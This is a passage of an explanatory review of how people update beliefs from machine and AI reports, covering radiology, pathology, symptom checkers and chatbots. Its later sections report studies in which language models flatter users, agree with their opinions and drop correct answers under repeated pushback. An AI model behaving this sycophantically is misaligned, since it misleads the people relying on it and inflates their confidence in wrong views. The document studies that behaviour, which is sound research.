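*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) lists some newer theories, which mostly refine the earlier ones. According to one, people judge how well the evidence fits each possibility from a few mental samples, so they react less strongly to it. According to another, attention takes effort, so people ignore part of the evidence.

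An experimenter can separate the main explanations by asking two questions whose correct answers are both near 70%. For the first, she draws a single red chip from one of the original bags, so the chance that the bag is the mostly red one is exactly 70%. For the second, she uses bags that are 55% and 45% red and again draws eight reds and four blues. The odds are then (55/45)⁴, or about 2.2, which gives 69%. Someone who underrates each chip will answer too low on both questions. Someone who combines chips badly will get the first question right but answer too low on the second. Someone who only avoids extreme numbers will get both right, because neither answer is extreme.

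Conservatism may also be a good habit applied in the wrong place. Everyday evidence often overlaps, as when three newspapers repeat the same press release. A person who has learned to discount repeated evidence will treat 12 chips as if there were fewer, even though the chips are independent.

### Two beliefs that can move too little

A machine report can affect what a reader believes about the case, such as whether a patient has pneumonia, and what they believe about how reliable the machine is. The belief about reliability changes when the reader finds out whether the machine was right.

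How far a reader should change her mind about a case depends on how reliable she thinks the program is. Suppose a program answers yes or no and is right with probability *r*, whichever answer is correct. When it answers yes, the reader should multiply her odds that the answer is yes by *r*/(1 − *r*). That is 9 if the program is right 90% of the time, but only 1.5 if it is right 60% of the time. So if the program is right 90% of the time but she has been slow to notice and still believes the figure is 60%, she will change her mind too little on each case, even if she applies Bayes' rule perfectly to that belief. An experiment that records only her answers on the cases can't show whether she underestimates the program or responds too weakly to reports she believes are reliable.

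### Radiologists with a program that beats most of them

The most detailed evidence on beliefs about cases comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), a working paper revised in November 2025. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients and estimated the probability that each patient had various conditions. They saw some X-rays alone, some with an AI program's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The program, trained on about 224,000 X-rays, did not use clinical history. Before starting, the radiologists read about the program's performance and looked at 50 examples of its output.

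To judge which answers were correct, Agarwal and colleagues counted a patient as having a condition if five experienced chest specialists gave it an average probability above 50%. That standard could be wrong, but they found the same pattern with several alternatives.

The program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists on two broad groups of conditions. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and an ideal combination of program and radiologist would have scored 0.88. Seeing the program's predictions shrank the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the program's by 18%, but the radiologists' average accuracy did not improve, whereas the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

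To find out what went wrong, the researchers fitted a version of Bayes' rule with two adjustable weights:

$$\log(\text{final odds})=b\times\log(\text{likelihood ratio of the prediction})+d\times\log(\text{own odds})$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the program is to give that prediction for a patient who has the condition than for one who doesn't. Both weights are 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule and knows how the program's predictions relate to her own. Estimating the weights requires the same radiologist's judgement of the same patient with and without the program, which 68 of the 227 radiologists provided. Agarwal and colleagues also used other radiologists' readings of each X-ray to correct for ordinary inconsistency, a problem the pathology experiment did not resolve.

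The best-fitting weights were 0.26 on the program's prediction and 0.87 on the radiologist's own judgement. Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition is 20% likely (odds of 1 to 4), and the program gives a prediction with a likelihood ratio of 9. If the prediction is independent of her own judgement, she should raise her estimate to 69% (odds of 9 to 4). With the estimated weights, she would raise it only to about 35% (leaving out a constant term in the model).

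Underweighting can't be the only problem, though, because in the experiment the program made decisions worse when it gave a middling probability and helped only when it gave a condition a very low one. A radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough changes her decision only when a perfect reasoner would have changed it too. She loses some of the program's help, but it never makes her decisions worse on average.

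Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to radiologists treating the program's prediction as independent of their own information, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose one patient in ten has a condition, and a radiologist who has looked at a particular patient's X-ray is 80% sure that the patient has it. When an X-ray looks that bad to her, the program usually gives a probability of about 70%, but this time it gives 30%. That is lower than she should expect, so it ought to make her less sure. If she treats the prediction as unrelated evidence, she becomes more sure, because 30% is higher than the one-in-ten rate among all patients.

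The radiologists' answers fit this account. When the program gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their own probabilities on average, where a perfect reasoner would have lowered them. The researchers estimate that in about a fifth of assessments, treating the prediction as independent led the radiologists in the wrong direction, and the program made them less accurate in those cases. Their accuracy improved in the quarter of assessments where ignoring the overlap led them in the right direction but, if anything, not far enough. Over all assessments, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

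The researchers chose this model by comparing how well several fitted the data, a comparison they had not registered in advance. They also leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of how the program worked. Distrust alone is a poor explanation, since only 16% of those who answered a closing survey thought the program was inaccurate. The weight of 0.26 might be a rough allowance for the overlap. A radiologist who knows that the program is looking at the same image could discount all its predictions by the same amount. That would be sensible on average but wrong in the cases where a prediction should have counted in the opposite direction.

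### When the reader and the machine make the same mistakes

The simple formula for the best weight on a machine's estimate assumed that its errors were independent of the reader's. To drop that assumption, let ρ be the correlation between the two sets of errors: 0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always rise and fall together. With weight *w* on the machine, the variance of the combined error is

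$$(1-w)^2\sigma_{\text{human}}^2+w^2\sigma_{\text{machine}}^2+2w(1-w)\rho\,\sigma_{\text{human}}\sigma_{\text{machine}}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives

$$w^*=\frac{\sigma_{\text{human}}^2-\rho\,\sigma_{\text{human}}\sigma_{\text{machine}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}^2+\sigma_{\text{machine}}^2-2\rho\,\sigma_{\text{human}}\sigma_{\text{machine}}}$$

Take the earlier reader, whose typical error is 10, and the machine whose typical error is 5. With independent errors, the best weight on the machine was 0.8. If the correlation is 0.5, it becomes

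$$w^*=\frac{100-0.5\times10\times5}{100+25-2\times0.5\times10\times5}=\frac{75}{75}=1$$

The reader should copy the machine's answer, because her own estimate adds no information. The table shows what happens at other correlations if she first guesses 30 and the machine gives 50.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on machine | Best final estimate | Typical error at best weight | Typical error at weight 0.5 |
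|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 46 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 47.5 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 50 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 0.7 | 1.18 | 53.6 | 4.8 | 7.0 |

In the last row, the best estimate is outside the range between the two answers. This happens because the reader tends to be wrong in the same direction as the machine, but by more, when their errors are strongly correlated. If her answer is 20 below the machine's, the truth is probably a little above the machine's.

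Correlation shifts the best weight towards whichever party is more accurate, which isn't always the machine. If the typical errors were swapped, a correlation of 0.5 would cut the best weight on the machine from 0.2 to 0. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight stays at 0.5 (unless the correlation is perfect, in which case the weight makes no difference).

A reader who ignores the correlation between her errors and the machine's loses a little accuracy. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and she gives the machine's estimate a weight of 0.8, as if the errors were independent. Her typical error is then 5.3, when copying the machine would have given 5. Her confidence is further off, because she will think her typical error is 4.5. She will also be too reassured when the machine agrees with her, since correlated errors mean they will often agree when both are wrong.

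Most of the radiologists were less accurate than the program and were reading the same images, so for them the overlap could be a reason to rely on the program more. But a radiologist with the clinical history knows something the program doesn't, which is a reason to give her own judgement some weight.

### Learning how reliable a machine is

Biswas and colleagues studied people's beliefs about an AI's reliability. They had 240 American adults do three tasks with what appeared to be a single AI assistant: spotting grammar errors, planning a day's travel, and answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60%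 on travel and 90% on pictures.

To work out how far people should have moved, Biswas and colleagues treated each person's starting belief as an imaginary record of past answers. Someone who starts at 60% with an imaginary record of ten answers is acting as if she had already seen six right and four wrong. The longer the record, the less one new answer should change her mind:

$$\text{change in belief}=\frac{\text{outcome}-\text{current belief}}{n_0+t}$$

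The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, *n*₀ is the length of the imaginary record, and *t* is the number of answers seen so far, including the new one.

The researchers estimated *n*₀ by asking people, before each task, what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. A person who starts at 60% and would go up to 64% or down to 54% has an imaginary record of nine answers. After a first correct answer, her belief should rise by 0.4/10, or 4 percentage points.

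On average, people moved 0.52 times as far as this rule required, so this person would rise by about 2 points. Other ways of handling implausible answers to the "what if" questions gave ratios between 0.47 and 0.49. The comparison already allows for people's initial doubts about the AI, because the rule is based on their own predictions.

The true shortfall may be smaller than half. Asking someone to imagine a single wrong answer draws her attention to it, and she may overstate how much it would affect her. The estimates of *n*₀ also come from only a few slider ratings, and random error in them can pull the measured ratio below 1 even when people update perfectly.

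Biswas and colleagues also found that people carried their beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. If someone rated the AI 10 points higher at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. The researchers call this a departure from rationality because they expect a rational person to start afresh when the task changes.

That seems too strict. Most people have found that a program that is good at one thing is often good at others, and participants couldn't know that the researchers had set each accuracy separately. A sensible person would carry over some belief from one task to the next, and it is hard to say whether 3 or 4 points in 10 is too much. Part of the link may also reflect personality, since people who generally trusted automation gave the AI higher starting ratings in every task. But personality can't explain all of it, because the order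 of tasks was random and the AI's actual accuracy in one task predicted people's starting belief in the next when the analysis left out what they had come to believe.

Believing that the AI was more accurate led people to let it answer more often, while greater confidence in themselves led them to let it answer less.

### Distrust of the source and attachment to a first answer

Unlike conservatism, distrust depends on who or what produced the report. An experimenter can isolate the effect of the source by changing only the report's supposed author. Stradi and Verdickt (2024) did this in *Man vs. Machine*, in experiments with 3,600 American participants. In the main experiment, people with some investing experience predicted the return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over the next year, then read a forecast of 5% and predicted again. Depending on the group, the forecast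 came from analysts at the bank Goldman Sachs, from the same analysts using AI, or from an AI model alone.

People generally moved about halfway from their first prediction to 5%, but they moved less when the analysts had used AI. They also found forecasts involving AI less credible, and Stradi and Verdickt think this is why they moved less. One difficulty with that explanation is that people rated the forecast from AI alone as the least credible of the three, but the clear reduction in movement that the researchers report is for the analysts who used AI.

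Conservatism alone would have affected all three groups equally, so the difference between them must come from what people thought of the source. It's unclear whether their distrust was a mistake, because the experiment doesn't show how accurate each kind of forecast is. The stock market is so hard to predict that moving halfway towards anyone's forecast could be too much.

People may also change their minds too little because they have already committed to an answer. Joaquin tested this by varying when people saw a machine's advice. Online workers, 183 in the final sample, played venture capitalists and estimated the chance that each of nine start-ups would succeed, using ratings of features such as leadership and competition. They had first practised on 18 other companies. Some saw the AI's estimate together with the ratings, others made their own estimate before seeing the AI's and then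 revised it, and the rest got no advice. The AI's estimates were always exactly right, but workers were told only that the AI was 80% accurate.

| When people saw the advice | Average distance of final estimate from the truth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Before estimating | 12.7 |
| After a first estimate | 18.6 |
| Never | 20.7 |

People who had given their own estimate first hardly benefited from perfect advice, and the gap between 18.6 and 20.7 could be due to chance. If their first estimates were as far off as those of people without advice, revising closed only about a tenth of the distance to the truth. Joaquin notes that people in older experiments usually moved further, 20% to 30% of the way towards advice. The gap between 12.7 and 18.6 is unlikely to be chance. Both groups had the same information before their final answer, so a difference in evidence can't explain the gap.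 Attachment to a first answer is a natural explanation.

Joaquin presents the experiment as a test of conservatism, but it is better evidence about the timing of advice than about conservatism in Edwards's sense. The people without advice did overestimate low chances and underestimate high ones, but they had learned what the ratings meant from only 18 examples. Someone who isn't sure how to read a company's profile should stay near the middle of the scale, and random errors would produce the same pattern.

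Earlier studies of when to show people advice, mostly advice from other people, had mixed results. Joaquin describes a series of experiments by Rader and colleagues in which people guessed someone's age from a photograph. When the advice was an extreme guess, people who saw it before making their own guess ended up closer to it than people who saw it afterwards. When the advice was a typical guess, people who saw it first ended up further from it.

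### How the same people can move too far and not far enough

Experiments on anchoring suggest that people move their estimates towards a machine's figure, while the experiments on conservatism suggest that they give it too little weight. Part of this conflict is a matter of labels. A person who moves halfway towards a machine's figure when she should move 80% of the way is conservative, but researchers who call any movement towards the figure anchoring would also call her anchored. The pathologists who moved about halfway towards a program's cell counts may have been in this position. If anchoring instead means giving a report too much weight, and conservatism means giving it too little, nobody can do both with the same report.

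The same person can give too much weight to one report and too little to another. Someone who discounts every report by about the same amount will rely too little on a machine's best answers and too much on its worst. The radiologists did something like this when they gained too little from the program's confident predictions and were misled by its uncertain ones. Griffin and Tversky's argument also implies that people will change their minds too much after a striking but unreliable report and too little after a dull but reliable one.

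The starting point matters too. Joaquin's two groups may both have adjusted too little, one from the machine's estimate and the other from their own. Staying close to the machine's estimate looked like a cure for bias because the machine was always right, but it would have looked like anchoring if the machine had been badly wrong.

Conservatism about a machine's reliability can even cause overreliance on its reports. Suppose someone believes that a grammar checker is right 70% of the time, as firmly as if she had seen it get seven of ten answers right. It then gets only three of the next ten right. By Bayes' rule, she should now believe it is right 10 times in 20, or 50% of the time. If she changes her estimate by only half as much as she should, she ends up at 60%. If she would be right 55% of the time without help, she should stop using the checker, but she keeps accepting its answers because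 she still thinks it is more accurate than she is.

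## Do people believe a machine report more readily when it agrees with them?

Conservatism makes people slow to revise their beliefs whichever way the evidence points, whereas confirmation bias makes them quickly accept evidence that agrees with them and look harder for faults in evidence that doesn't. In the classic demonstration, published in 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty two made-up accounts of research on whether it deters murder. One concluded that it does and the other that it doesn't. Students on each side thought the research that supported their own view was better done and more convincing. After reading both accounts, they reported holding their original view more strongly than before.

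Raymond Nickerson's 1998 review treats confirmation bias as largely unintentional. According to the summary of his review in *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), the bias is stronger when a person is firmly committed to a belief, when the evidence is ambiguous, when its source seems credible, and when the person wants to reach a particular conclusion. All of these could apply to someone who has decided what is wrong with her and then consults a symptom checker. The bias also affects which evidence people look for, but someone who already has a report only has to decide what to make of it.

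### A symptom checker that agrees or disagrees

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues had 81 people read short descriptions of patients. For each patient, participants chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recommendation they believed came from an AI, and chose and rated again. Each person judged eight patients, for a total of 648 trials. The recommendation agreed with the participant's first choice for four patients and contradicted it for the other four.

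| | After agreement | After contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Participant changed the diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time to final choice | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

Participants heard half of the recommendations in a human-like voice, with breaths and hesitations, and half in a flat, mechanical one. They rated the human-like voice as warmer and more trustworthy, but the researchers found no sign that it affected any of these results. (For changes of diagnosis, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect, because only four changes followed agreement.)

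The participants were a convenience sample, and 85% were under 35. The researchers recruited 16 of them at a live event in exchange for a slice of pizza and the rest through their own extended networks. The researchers, none of whom is a medical professional, wrote all the recommendations in advance. They didn't score any diagnosis as correct, so the experiment can't show whether people were right to change their minds.

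They attribute the confidence result to confirmation bias, arguing that an unbiased person would lose about as much confidence after a contradiction as she gains after agreement. But the loss and the gain need not be similar in size for an unbiased person.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose a person answers two-choice questions correctly 60% of the time, a machine answers them correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, both will be right on 48 and both wrong on 8. So they will agree on 56, and the shared answer will be right on 48 of those, or 86%. They will disagree on the other 44, and the machine will be right on 32 of those, or 73%.

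A Bayesian who starts 60% confident should therefore be 86% confident once the machine agrees with her. If it disagrees, she should switch to its answer and be 73% confident in that. Her confidence in her final answer rises either way, but twice as much after agreement.

The difference is larger with three possible answers, as in the experiment, because two independent judges are less likely to choose the same wrong one. If the accuracies stay the same and wrong answers are spread evenly, agreement should raise her confidence from 60% to 92%, while a contradiction should make her switch to the machine's answer with 67% confidence. Participants behaved much like this. When they switched after a contradiction, they were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one, a quarter of the gain after agreement.

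The other results don't need a bias to explain them either. The researchers accept that anyone who gives the machine some weight will change her diagnosis more often when the machine contradicts it. She will also take longer, because she has to decide whether to change it.

People who kept their diagnosis despite a contradiction are harder to explain, because they lost only 0.36 points of confidence on average, while participants gained 0.96 points after agreement. A Bayesian who keeps her answer must think that she is more accurate than the machine. If she is right 80% of the time and the machine 60%, and there are three possible answers, agreement should raise her confidence by 12 percentage points and a contradiction should lower it by 13.

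This is the best evidence of bias in the experiment, but it compares different groups. The 0.96 averages everyone, including people who trusted the machine enough to switch when it contradicted them. Those who kept their diagnosis probably trusted the machine less, and may have gained less when it agreed. The data are public, so someone could check whether the people who rarely switched gained more from agreement than they lost from contradiction.

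Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also cite a clearer case from 2020, though the advice in it came from a human partner. Andreas Kappes and others let people change a bet on their own judgement after seeing the partner's. People took account of how strong the partner's opinion was when the partner agreed with them, but not when the partner disagreed. A Bayesian would use the strength of the opinion in both cases.

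### Trusting a machine because it agrees

In 2024, Anna Bashkirova and Dario Krpan asked mental-health professionals and students to make a preliminary diagnosis from a written case, then showed them a mock AI recommendation on triage. According to Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, participants trusted the recommendation more and were more likely to accept it when it matched their own diagnosis. Psychologists who rated their own expertise highly were especially sceptical of recommendations that differed from their view.

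It can be reasonable to trust a machine more because it agrees with you, even though this sounds circular. Suppose a psychologist is 80% sure of her diagnosis and there is only one alternative. She doesn't know whether the program is good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right half the time), and thinks the two equally likely. If it agrees with her, the chance that it is good rises from 50% to 60%. If it contradicts her, the chance falls to 34%. In the same way, anyone would doubt a thermometer that read 50°C in a cool room. The surer she is of her own judgement, the more a contradiction should count against the program, so the experts' extra scepticism may be reasonable too.

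However, she shouldn't ignore the program just because she doubts it. If it contradicts her diagnosis, her confidence in that diagnosis should still fall from 80% to 63%.

The same figures help show which part of the death-penalty result was a mistake. Suppose a student is 80% sure of her view and reads one study that supports it and one that opposes it. Before learning the results, she thinks each study is as likely to be good (right 90% of the time) as poor (right half the time). After reading both, she should think there is a 55% chance that the supporting study is good and a 26% chance that the opposing one is. But the two results cancel out, so she should still be 80% sure of her view. In this simple model, it is reasonable for her to rate the supporting study more highly, but not to become more convinced of her view.

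The psychologists put more trust in recommendations that matched their own, just as the students gave a higher rating to the study they agreed with. The psychologists' extra trust would be a bias only if it was more than their confidence in their own diagnoses justified.

### When both are wrong

A machine's mistake can also reinforce a person's own, which researchers call false confirmation. In one study of doctors assessing ear infections, these cases made up two thirds of all errors, and hardly any of the doctors revised a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed.

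False confirmation can do serious harm to patients without anyone being biased. In the example with two possible answers, 8 of the 56 shared answers are wrong, and the person cannot tell which. The problem gets worse if the person and the machine tend to make the same mistakes. If the machine erred only on questions the person also got wrong, they would agree on 80 of the 100 questions and be wrong on 20 of those 80, so agreement would justify only 75% confidence.

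In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) looked for false confirmation in tumour-cell estimates that pathologists made first without and then with a program's figure. Among cases where both estimates were wrong by more than five percentage points, they compared those where the program's figure was within 15 points of the first estimate with those where it was further away.

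| | Program's figure close to first estimate | Program's figure further away |
|---|---|---|
| Number of estimates | 78 | 139 |
| Weight on own first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight on program's figure | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The pathologists seem to have given the program more weight when it agreed with them, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that it triggered confirmation bias. But the way they selected cases could by itself produce some of this difference. When the program's figure was close to the pathologist's first estimate, they included the case only if both figures and the final estimate were all too high or all too low. This excludes cases where the program's figure and the final estimate erred in opposite directions, which tend to be cases where the two are far apart. They didn't apply this condition when the program's figure was further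 from the first estimate. Also, when the first estimate and the program's figure are close together, it is hard to separate their effects on the final estimate by regression.

It would also be reasonable to give less weight to a figure far from one's own, because the program was badly wrong on some images and a surprising figure was more likely to be one of those errors. The pathologists' greater confidence when the program agreed with them is also consistent with Bayes' rule, although it was misplaced in these cases.

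Rosbach and colleagues expected the ten-second countdown to make confirmation bias worse. The further the program's figure was from a pathologist's first estimate, the further her final estimate was from the program's figure, but the countdown instead weakened this relationship, lowering the slope from 0.65 to 0.56. The slope falls whenever people rely more on the program, whether or not it agrees with them, so the drop is weak evidence about confirmation bias.

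### When the machine repeats what its user said

A machine's agreement is evidence that a person is right only if the machine didn't get its answer from that person. In the self-diagnosis experiment, agreement was not evidence, because the software determined whether it would agree before the participant chose a diagnosis, and participants had no way to know this.

Suppose the machine that is right 80% of the time sometimes just repeats the person's answer, and answers independently the rest of the time. If it echoes her on a share *e* of questions, the chance that an answer they share is right is

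$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{agree})=\frac{0.6\,[e+0.8(1-e)]}{0.6\,[e+0.8(1-e)]+0.4\,[e+0.2(1-e)]}$$

| Share of answers that are echoes | How often the machine agrees | Chance a shared answer is right | Chance her answer is right after a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56% | 86% | 27% |
| 25% | 67% | 76% | 27% |
| 50% | 78% | 69% | 27% |
| 75% | 89% | 64% | 27% |
| 100% | 100% | 60% | (never happens) |

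When a machine tends to echo its user's views, its agreement becomes more common and less informative. Its contradictions remain just as informative, because a machine that contradicts its user can't be echoing her. Users should therefore react more strongly to contradiction than to agreement, but people with confirmation bias do the reverse.

Language models tend, to some extent, to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini two-option questions and a user's opinion on each. Without special instructions, the model chose the option that matched the user's opinion 72% to 80% of the time, depending on the set of questions, where 50% would be neutral.

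They also asked it factual questions and then repeatedly challenged its answers, as a user with a mistaken view might. By the end, it gave the right answer 60% of the time by default, 82% when they had told it to put accuracy before agreement, and 9% when they had told it to agree with the user. Yet all three versions did about equally well on questions without any opinion or pressure from a user. A model's accuracy on an ordinary test therefore doesn't show how strongly its agreement with a user suggests that the user is right.

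A person can become almost certain of a claim if a machine repeats her own view and she mistakes the repetition for independent evidence. Suppose she is 60% sure of the claim and asks a machine that she believes is 80% accurate. If it agrees three times and she counts each reply as independent evidence, her confidence will rise to 86%, then 96%, then 99%. If the machine was only repeating her view, she is no more likely to be right than before.

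Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a more general version of this. Imagine a person who has seen some data, *d*₀, and is considering several hypotheses. She picks one, with a probability equal to her belief in it, and tells a chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would give her a new example, *d*₁, drawn from the real world. A sycophantic one gives her an example drawn from what her chosen hypothesis predicts. If she applies Bayes' rule as though the example came from the real world, then, averaged over the hypotheses she might pick and the examples she might get,

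$$\mathbb{E}\left[P(h\mid d_0,d_1)\right]=P(h\mid d_0)$$

for every hypothesis *h*. On average, people who talk to such a chatbot get no closer to the truth. But each of them keeps seeing examples that fit her own hypothesis, so she becomes surer of it. Her only mistake is about where the examples come from. She doesn't need to have confirmation bias to end up looking as if she did.

### Do agreeable chatbots make people more certain?

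Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with 557 people, who tried to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that increase by two. Participants stated a hypothesis, rated how likely it was to be right, and received a new sequence from a chatbot. They repeated these steps once, then gave a third hypothesis and rating.

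| How the chatbot chose sequences | Discovered the rule | Change in confidence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People did about as badly with the chatbot that had no instructions as with the one instructed to confirm their guesses. In another group, the chatbot had instructions to praise people's thinking but none on how to choose sequences, and 11.8% of people discovered the rule. The choice of sequences may therefore matter more than flattery.

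The experiment had no group that worked without a chatbot, so it doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot leaves people worse off than no chatbot. Dropouts may also have distorted the measured changes in confidence, since 16% of people who saw random sequences never gave a final rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

Cheng and colleagues studied subjects that people care about more, in two experiments with 1,604 people for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). In one, people read about a dispute and then a response that either affirmed their side or reflected what most people thought. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. Batista and Griffiths report that the sycophantic versions left people more convinced they were in the right and less willing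 to make up. People also trusted those versions more.

Batista and Griffiths also describe a 2025 study by Rathje and others, in which short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. But Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that ordinary chatbots had no such effect in that study. They also point out that Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot instructed to flatter with one instructed not to, so that comparison doesn't show how using a chatbot differs from deciding alone.

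Conlon and Schwardmann made that comparison with 1,510 American adults, who each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. For each one, they first said which way they were leaning. They then chose either without help, after chatting with an ordinary chatbot, or after chatting with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning.

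Yet the ordinary chatbot moved people away from their first leaning. The gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions was about a fifth smaller among those who used it than among those who decided without help. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted that the gap would grow. Chatbot users were also more accurate on questions that had a right answer, and more certain of their choices.

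The table of echoes may help reconcile this finding with the number game. A machine that echoes half the time is still informative, and the ordinary chatbot in this experiment also raised considerations that people had overlooked. In the number game, a chatbot that picked only sequences to fit the person's guess gave her no reason to doubt that guess.

The results for Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot are more worrying. It raised people's certainty by more than the ordinary chatbot did but seems to have improved their accuracy by less, although the accuracy difference was not always statistically clear. People who fully allowed for its sycophancy would have become less certain than users of the ordinary chatbot. The more sycophantic chatbot had no clear overall effect on the gap between people's choices.

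Naveed and Fain found less difference between chatbots. They had 200 people discuss three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. On average, people became 0.38 points more confident on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between versions. Confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the version that put accuracy first, compared with 4% for the default. But it also fell in 10% with the most sycophantic version, so sycophancy doesn't fully explain the pattern.

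People trusted the accuracy-first version less than the default one and found it less respectful. Its instructions changed both its tone and how often it agreed with them, so they may have disliked the tone rather than the disagreement.

Hinduja, Ebel and colleagues (2025) report preliminary results in *Confirmation Bias in Human-AI Interactions*. They found strong confirmation bias in people's overall beliefs, but neither working with an AI nor getting guidance on how to prompt it changed the bias significantly.

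### Chatbots that remember their users

*Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots* (Du, 2025), which presents no new data, argues that a chatbot tends to stay consistent with what the user has already said in a conversation. The user may then take its replies as independent support for her view. If the chatbot keeps a memory of past conversations, it can also echo an opinion she expressed weeks earlier, which could be harder to notice because she may have forgotten what she said.

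Suppose a user thinks there is a 70% chance that a politician's approval rating will rise. A chatbot that has no information about her puts the chance at 50%, and she averages the two estimates to get 60%. If the chatbot has a record of her opinion and factors it in, its estimate might be 60% instead. She should then accept 60%, because that figure already includes her view. If she averages again, she will end up at 65%, having counted her own opinion twice.

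In *AI-Induced Confirmation Bias*, Thaler and Wang (2026) have designed a trial at University College London to test whether people make this mistake. They registered it in August 2026 and plan to recruit 1,000 participants. Each participant will first spend five minutes telling an AI interviewer what they think of President Trump's policies on trade and the economy, and whether they expect public approval of those policies to rise or fall. Participants will then estimate the chance that his approval rating on each topic will rise over the next month, and will be paid up to $2, depending on their accuracy.

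About a fifth of participants will have no AI assistance. Nearly all the others will be randomly assigned an assistant that either can or can't see their interview. Thaler and Wang expect that when the assistant can see the interviews, its predictions will differ more between people who expect a rise and people who expect a fall, and so will people's own final predictions. If people allowed fully for the assistant having seen their interview, their final predictions should be no further apart than if it hadn't.

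The researchers also plan to estimate how much weight people give to their own prior view and to the assistant's prediction. People who allow for the assistant's memory should give their own view less weight when the assistant already knows it. This will be hard to measure because the researchers will ask people beforehand only whether they expect a rise or a fall, and will have to infer the exact starting predictions from the answers of people who had no assistant. The main analyses also leave out anyone who chooses not to consult the assistant, and these people may be the most wary of it.

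Thaler and Wang planned to finish the experiment by 30 September 2026. The registry entry, last updated on 27 August, lists the trial as still in development and contains no results.

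## Does checking a machine report catch its errors?

Many organisations rely on someone to check machine reports, but the value of a check depends on the share of errors it catches. Suppose software extracts 1,000 entries from company reports and gets 50 wrong. A checker who catches 80% of the errors leaves 10 in the data, and one who catches 40% leaves 30. People who use the data later may know only that someone checked it. If they assume the checker caught 80% of the errors when the true figure was 40%, they will expect 1% of the entries to be wrong when 3% are.

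People checking a machine report miss errors because they are rushed, tired or unfamiliar with the subject. They may also miss them because of confirmation bias, if they look mainly for signs that the machine is right.

### Testing what you expect to be true

In 1960 the British psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the sequence 2-4-6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it. They proposed sequences of their own, and he told them whether each one fitted. Many students thought the rule was "numbers that increase by two" and tried sequences such as 8-10-12. These all fitted, so the students became confident and announced their rule, which was wrong. Wason's rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six students found it without announcing a wrong rule first. (The chatbot experiment by Batista and Griffiths used the same task with a different rule.)

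A student could have discovered her mistake by trying a sequence that her own rule excluded, such as 1-2-3. Psychologists often cite the task as a demonstration of confirmation bias. But in 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued that trying cases you expect to fit, which they called positive testing, is often the best way to find out you are wrong.

Suppose a bank's software flags 50 of 1,000 payments as fraudulent. Fifty payments really are fraudulent, but only 35 of those are among the ones it flagged. It has therefore flagged 15 honest payments and missed 15 fraudulent ones. A checker who examines a flagged payment has a 30% chance of finding a mistake (15 in 50). If she examines an unflagged one, her chance is 1.6% (15 in 950). More generally, if the software flags a share *p* of payments, the same share is really fraudulent, and each kind of mistake makes up a share *x* of all payments,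 then

$$P(\text{mistake}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{x}{p},\qquad P(\text{mistake}\mid\text{not flagged})=\frac{x}{1-p}$$

So when fraud is rare, it makes sense to check the alerts first.

In Wason's task this strategy fails because every sequence that increases by two also fits his broader rule, so no such sequence can prove a student wrong. The same can happen with software that raises too few alerts. If all its alerts are correct, someone who checks only the alerts will think it is perfect, however much fraud it misses.

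### How true facts can support a false answer

Positive testing does no harm if the test could have come out differently. It can mislead when a checker finds something that fits the machine's claim but would have been there even if the claim were false.

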